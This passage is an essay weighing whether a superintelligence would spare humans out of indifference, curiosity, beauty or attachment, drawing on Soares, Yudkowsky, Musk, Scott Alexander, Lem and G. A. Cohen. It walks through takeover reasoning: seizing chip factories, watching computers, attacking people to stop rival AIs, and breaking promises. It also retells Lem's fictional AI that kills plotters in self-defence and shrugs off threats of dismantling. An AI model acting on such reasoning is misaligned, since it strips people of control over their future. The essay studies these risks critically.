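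Soares argues that this second comparison doesn't make us safe. A mind that could use the Sun could also burn the biosphere, and this would be worth doing whenever it yielded more energy than it took. The mind could also kill us without touching us, because Earth would freeze if it took all the sunlight.

### The next superintelligence

Soares gives another reason to expect an indifferent AI to kill us. People who have built one superintelligence might build a second with different goals, which could seriously threaten the first. The ant comparison fails here because ants can't build anything that competes with us. Schmidhuber himself says that beings take an interest in possible competitors.

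As with any attempt to take control of the world, the decision to attack humans would depend mainly on which option gave the mind the lower risk of losing everything. If that risk is 1 in 100,000 when it leaves humans alone and 1 in 1,000,000 when it attacks, both the maximiser and the nearly satisfied mind do better by attacking, and if the risks are reversed, both do better by leaving us alone. Earth's sunlight is worth too little to change the decision in either case.

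Soares thinks it would probably be easier for the mind to take humans apart than to make everything it builds strong enough to withstand whatever superintelligence they make next. But the mind could instead take over the factories that make advanced chips, or watch every large computer, and either might be easier than killing 8 billion people. So his argument is better evidence that a superintelligence would control us than that it would exterminate us. We might keep our lives and most of our world, but we would no longer be able to decide whether to build another mind.

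### What humans could offer in return

Perhaps the superintelligence would rather trade with us. David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If both countries want thirty hot dogs and thirty buns and don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia can make fifteen hot dogs and sixty buns, Sylvania can make forty-five hot dogs, and they can exchange thirty buns for fifteen hot dogs. Each country still gets thirty of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

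Ricardo's result compares trading only with not trading, and not with taking Sylvania's land. Suppose a superintelligence can prove a thousand theorems with the sunlight people need to prove one. It would get more theorems by taking the sunlight than by letting us keep it and buying ours. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of keeping them, and their numbers fell dramatically. Soares notes that the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around.

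Another reply is that complex systems are worth more intact. A heap of steel can't produce electricity the way a power station with its engineers does. Soares accepts a version of this for cows, which survive partly because we can't yet rearrange their atoms into something more useful to us. But this would protect us only until a superintelligence could make something better out of the same materials, which might not take long.

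Trade would protect people while the superintelligence needed them, and a little concern for them could protect them once it had the resources of a star. The most dangerous time might be in between, when machines could run the power stations without people but Earth still provided most of its resources.

People could try to bargain for their later safety during the early stage, while the mind still needs them. A maximiser should be willing to promise them Earth's sunlight forever in return for any help that raised its chance of getting the Sun by more than half a billionth. Keeping one power station running might be enough. But it is difficult to make sure that the mind keeps its promise when it no longer needs people. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trade with it. This would solve the problem if people could check that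 the mind had really adopted that goal.

Caution is another reason for the mind to spare us, at least for a while. It can't easily undo an extinction, and it may not be certain that humans will never be useful. Waiting would be cheap, since leaving Earth its light for another thousand years would cost less than 10⁻¹⁶ of what the Sun will emit in 5 billion. But a cautious mind would also worry about what we might build in those thousand years. It could keep a small, closely watched population instead, or only our genomes, if all it wanted was insurance. (Whether it would find people interesting enough to keep more of them is a separate question.)

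### Golem and Honest Annie

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined two machines that seem to behave as the argument from indifference predicts. In his story, the United States has spent $276 billion on computers meant to plan its wars. One of them, Golem XIV, tells a group of military experts that it has no interest in the supremacy of Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. A more powerful machine, Honest Annie (short for "annihilator"), stops answering questions after nine months of education. The Pentagon lends both to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem lectures on philosophy.

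Irving Creve, the fictional scholar who introduces the lectures, writes that Golem has only curiosity in common with us. Since it has no interest in power, he thinks there is no danger of such machines taking over humanity. Golem still runs on electricity supplied by humans, but Annie doesn't need it. According to Golem, she releases nuclear energy by thinking, in a way human physicists would consider impossible.

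The afterword, which first appeared in 1981 according to Telltale Books' *Afterword (Golem XIV)*, makes Creve's confidence look less secure. A group of terrorists called the Hussites, short for "Humanity Salvation Squad", plan to send a truck full of dynamite into the Institute's underground car park. On the first attempt, the truck's brakes jam. On the next, the radio transmitter meant to steer it breaks down. Then two of the plotters fall ill with meningitis, and a back-up team is caught in a fire. Finally, the dynamite explodes while the Hussites are loading it, killing four of them. Each accident happens farther from the Institute than the one before.

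Richard Popp, a former colleague of Creve's who narrates the afterword, believes that Annie was responsible, though he admits he can't prove it. He bases this partly on his belief that Golem would have been more subtle and would not have let the plotters notice a pattern. He thinks Annie ignored people as long as they didn't disturb her, and compares her to a man at his desk who chases the flies away once or twice and, when they keep coming back, gets up and swats them without wondering why they came.

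If Popp is right, Annie killed four people even though she needed nothing that humans need. She could have done so without anger, just because she preferred not to be blown up. Lem has said that while writing Golem's lecture he concluded that a brain can be separated from a personality.

Even if this was self-defence, people who don't make bombs might still have reason to fear Annie, because she would decide what counted as a disturbance, and she gave no recognisable warning. She also might not distinguish between the plotters and everyone else. The Hussites go on to build an atomic bomb, intending to threaten a city unless the government destroys both machines. Popp thinks there might have been a catastrophe if the government had given in. "We might have been treated like flies," he says.

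Golem and Annie fall silent before the Hussites can issue their threat. In its last lecture, Golem had explained that a much larger mind would need an ocean to cool it, and that a still larger one would melt the continents, so a mind that keeps growing has to leave its planet. Popp believes the two machines left for this reason, though he can't rule out that they came to a bad end on the way.

Lem made it easy for his machines to leave us in peace. Annie has a private supply of energy, so it doesn't compete with people for electricity, and neither machine leaves a working copy behind. A maximiser that needed cooling might use the ocean before it left. Golem and Annie also do nothing to stop people from building another machine like them. A mind that wanted to do as much mathematics as possible would have a reason to prevent that before leaving, since the new machine could follow it into space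 and compete for the same stars.

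## Whether it would protect humans as interesting or beautiful

In Popp's comparison, Annie notices people only when they bother her. A superintelligence that found people fascinating might look after them instead. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has made this hope central to his plan for safe AI.

### Musk's argument

In a talk on Twitter in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Shin (2023) reports in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* that Musk thought all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than we are. According to NBC San Diego, he preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

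By November 2025 Elon Musk had added beauty to truth and curiosity. He told the interviewer Nikhil Kamath that these were the three most important things for AI, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. He said an AI forced to believe falsehoods might go insane, and a curious one would rather watch humanity continue than exterminate it. He found beauty harder to describe and didn't explain how a sense of it would protect anyone. StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* quotes him as saying that an AI with a sense of beauty will bring "a great future".

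Musk gave his fullest account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. An AI can't understand the universe if it doesn't exist, so it would want intelligence to survive and spread. It would also want to know where humanity is heading, so it would want humanity to go on. The first of these reasons does little for us, since Musk expects nearly all intelligence to be artificial before long. The second needs several steps:

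- The AI wants interesting or beautiful things to exist.
- Humans are interesting or beautiful.
- So the AI will keep humans in existence.
- It will also keep them well, because they are more interesting or beautiful that way.

Musk claims only that this is likely, and he doesn't claim that humans would stay in charge. He told Patel that it would be foolish to expect to control something with a million times our intelligence. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that AI would control itself, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that he expects AI to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Chimpanzees have no say over the reserve's borders, so even if every step of the argument holds, humans could survive in comfort and still lose control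 over their future.

In December Musk went further, saying he wants to "imbue AI" with the values of free action and free thought, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). In a later translation by Huxiu, he praises a proposal that AI should maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. A superintelligence with that goal might protect us even if it found us dull, but the goal is directly about humans and doesn't follow from curiosity or taste.

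### More interesting than rocks

Musk often compares Earth with Mars, which he likes but considers "a bunch of rocks". Most people would agree that Earth is more interesting, but a superintelligence could do many things with Earth besides making it like Mars. Patel told Musk that we may be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn us into.

Musk replied that the AI would gain only a few more identical robots by eliminating humanity, and would lose all the information humanity contains. This is a better argument than the one about rocks. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that even mild curiosity could be reason enough to spare us, if the AI had no better use for that light than making another identical robot.

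A superintelligence that found humans interesting would probably still have something better to do than protect them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why an AI that got bored with identical robots wouldn't make different ones. Suppose a mind loved variety and gave every equally interesting kind of thing an equal share of the Sun's output. Humanity's share would at least equal the sunlight that now reaches Earth only if there were no more than about 2.2 billion such kinds. Sixteen letters of DNA can form 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, different sequences, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters. Most of the possible variants would be no more interesting than we are to one another, but a superintelligence could also design creatures without DNA.

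We are the only species known to have evolved the ability to do mathematics, and a species that a superintelligence designed would be no evidence of how that happens. A superintelligence that wanted to understand how intelligence arises would have good reason to study us before it did anything drastic.

A superintelligence might not be interested in the parts of us that we care about, though. In his blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander suggests that the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans might be how their fingerprints form, while their cooking follows from a few facts about taste receptors. A curious AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone on sludge.

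### After it has studied us

Alexander's shortest objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. He adds that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but then went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

A mind that values compression progress would lose interest in us in the same way once it had learned our patterns. Musk could answer that humanity keeps changing, so there will always be more to learn. That would make us a lasting source of new data, but not necessarily the best one. Alexander suspects that after studying human happiness for a thousand years, a superintelligence might find a race of intelligent lizards more appealing. If the AI mainly wants to know where humanity is going, Mowshowitz notes that "nowhere" is the easiest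 answer to be sure of.

A mind that wants information about people may not need the people themselves. A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. At ten bytes per synapse, a record of all 8 billion living brains would take about 6.4 × 10²⁵ bits. DNA can hold two bits per letter, or about 3.6 × 10²¹ bits per gram, so the whole record would weigh about 18 kilograms. Ten bytes may be far too few, but a record a million times larger would still fit on a large cargo ship. A mind with this record could take the sunlight we need to live and lose very little of the information it already knew how to get about us.

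The record wouldn't show what people would have done next, which Musk thinks the AI would want to see, but the AI could simulate it. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate humans in whatever situations it liked. Most scientists would prefer a simulation to real history because they could run it a thousand times, changing one thing each time. The AI would still need some real people for as long as it doubted that its simulations were accurate, and nobody knows how long that would be.

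Interest can endanger even something irreplaceable. As the great auk, a large flightless seabird, became rare in the early nineteenth century, collectors paid more for its skins and eggs. In 1844, Icelandic fishermen killed the last known breeding pair for a dealer.

### Symmetry and farmed chickens

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask how a superintelligence would treat humans if it wanted living ones and would accept no substitute. They replace truth and beauty with symmetry, which sounds less noble and so makes mistakes easier to see.

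Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that loved symmetry could get more of it by replacing humans than by preserving them. Humans have matching left and right sides and make many car wheels, but the AI could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical and build factories that made better wheels. Even if the AI had a strange idea of symmetry by which humans did very well, the people alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person or design better ones, and it would get more of them from the same resources by using less to store each one.

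Schmidhuber's formula for beauty has a similar result. By that formula, eight billion copies of one person are much more beautiful than eight billion different people, because the copies take far fewer bits to describe. Adding "eight billion times" to a description of one person is enough to describe them all.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare our position with that of chickens. People have no cheaper way to make eggs than to have hens lay them, so chickens are in no danger of extinction. But farms that care mainly about the number of eggs keep hens in terrible conditions. Farmers have also changed the birds. The chicken's wild ancestor lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year and a modern hen about 300, and some meat chickens now have breasts so large that they can't walk. If anyone learns to make eggs more cheaply without hens, most hens will disappear. Some people do press farms to treat chickens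 better, but they do it because they care about chickens, not eggs.

A lover of beauty could harm us even if it cared about how we looked and lived, and not just about a product like eggs. People who love the look of pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Many of these breeders are devoted to their pugs, but they selected for the look of the face and not for how well the dogs could breathe.

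An AI that protected humans because it found them interesting would be no more likely to keep them happy than one that found them beautiful. If Tolstoy was right that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way, an AI that values variety should prefer the unhappy ones. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group.

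One kind of curiosity would favour our freedom. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees behave in the wild has to leave them there and interfere as little as possible. A superintelligence that wanted to know how humans behave on their own would likewise have to leave us alone. That might include leaving us to our wars and diseases, since curing malaria, for example, would change the behaviour it was studying. It would also have to keep preferring this question to any that required experiments on us. Humans have had both kinds of curiosity about chimpanzees, and have put some in reserves and infected others with hepatitis to test vaccines.

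### Truth and training

Musk's other value, truth, is meant to keep the AI sane. His favourite example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take its crew to a monolith without letting them learn about it. As Musk tells the story, HAL concludes that it must deliver them dead. He takes this to mean that nobody should force an AI to lie.

That may be good advice, but an AI that never lied could still kill people. Patel pointed out that Nazi and Soviet physicists made real discoveries, so people can be scrupulous about truth in physics while serving terrible ends. Musk answered that such scientists were stuck in systems they couldn't escape, and mentioned Wernher von Braun, who got into trouble with the Nazis for saying that he only wanted to go to the moon. Von Braun is a poor example, because although the Gestapo did arrest him in 1944, his love of space travel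 didn't keep him from going back to building V-2 rockets, which thousands of concentration-camp prisoners died making.

Alexander also raises a practical problem, which he considers more basic. Developers can't simply write "be curious" into a modern AI. They reward behaviour that looks curious, and many goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore jungles and moons enthusiastically during training. Once it was powerful enough, it might prefer an empty solar system, because it could know everything about it. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate matters.

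Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to favour something we would find very boring. Schmidhuber's formula supports this, since it rewards an agent for boxes of encrypted zeros.

xAI has already had trouble of this kind. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall what happened when the company told its model, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them well. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is evidence about a chatbot's instructions and not about a superintelligence's final goals, but it does suggest that the company couldn't reliably get the truth-seeking it wanted.

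Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious, and if it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to obey. Musk worried about programming morality partly because a machine trained towards one goal might flip to the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence that this happens, but notes that if it did, curiosity would be no safer a goal than morality, since a curious AI could flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

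### Cherishing what already exists

All these objections assume that a mind will replace something it values whenever something better comes along. People who love art often don't behave like that. Museum curators would be horrified by a proposal to dissolve a Rembrandt and use its pigments to make a slightly better painting.

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended wanting to conserve valuable things that already exist. He was a lifelong socialist and did not mean the existing distribution of wealth. He distinguished between valuing a thing and wanting as much value as possible. Someone who wants only the most value would consider any more valuable replacement for a painting an improvement, while someone who values the painting itself has a reason to keep it even if the replacement would be better.

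Cohen called this particular valuing. He also described personal valuing, in which a thing matters to someone because of its connection with her. His example was an eraser he had owned since he became a lecturer. It had begun as a cube and worn down to a dingy lump, and he would not have wanted to exchange it even for an identical one.

Cohen thought that replacing things was sometimes acceptable. Suppose a building has a value of 10 and we could replace it with one worth *v*. A maximiser would do so if *v* was more than 10, but someone with Cohen's attitude would do so only if *v* was more than 10 + *b*, where *b* measures her attachment to the existing building. If *b* is 3, she would turn down a replacement worth 12 and accept one worth 14.

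A superintelligence that valued living people in this way would be much safer than a merely curious one. It wouldn't exchange us for lizards or for more symmetrical clones. A record of us wouldn't satisfy it, just as a photograph of a Rembrandt doesn't replace a lost painting. It also wouldn't necessarily lose interest once it understood us, because people can go on loving a painting after they know every detail of it.

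A slight attachment to humans could stop a superintelligence from taking our sunlight, but might not stop it from attacking us to prevent us from building a rival. A maximiser that valued the Sun's whole output at 1 and existing humans at one millionth would leave us the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is worth less than a billionth to it. But if attacking us cut its risk of losing everything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the attack would be worth 9 × 10⁻⁶ to it. That is 20,000 times the value of our sunlight and nine times the value it places on us, so the attachment would not prevent the attack.

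The mind would probably try to avoid the choice, for example by seizing the chip factories, which would reduce the risk without destroying anyone it cherished. Cohen's attitude therefore protects humans better from extinction than from loss of control.

Finding humans interesting or beautiful could even lead a superintelligence to control them. A museum that owns a Rembrandt drawing keeps it in the dark most of the time because light would fade it. This does the drawing no harm, since it has no plans of its own. But protecting people in the same way could mean stopping them from carrying out plans that are dangerous. A superintelligence that cherished each living person as they are might forbid mountaineering, for example. It might also see no reason to let anyone be born, because it could be attached to the people who already exist without wanting new ones.

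To avoid this, the mind would have to value people as creatures that run their own lives. Keeping them that way means letting them make their own decisions, including some bad ones. If the mind valued this more than anything it could gain by controlling us, we would be fully safe. But that attachment would be very like respect for persons, which a mind could lack even if it loved every drawing by Rembrandt.

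Curiosity and taste don't guarantee even the weaker attitude. Schmidhuber's formulas count bits, and don't distinguish an existing thing from an equally compressible replacement. Someone who cherishes a thing cares whether it exists, but Kant's pure pleasure in beauty involves no such concern. Designers could try to give a superintelligence Cohen's attitude as a separate goal, and if they succeeded, the superintelligence would have Gandhi's reason for keeping it. They would have to do this deliberately, because even humans with good taste don't always have that attitude. According to the Renaissance biographer Giorgio Vasari, Pope Julius II, a major patron of art, had frescoes by Piero della Francesca in the Vatican destroyed so that Raphael could paint on the same walls.
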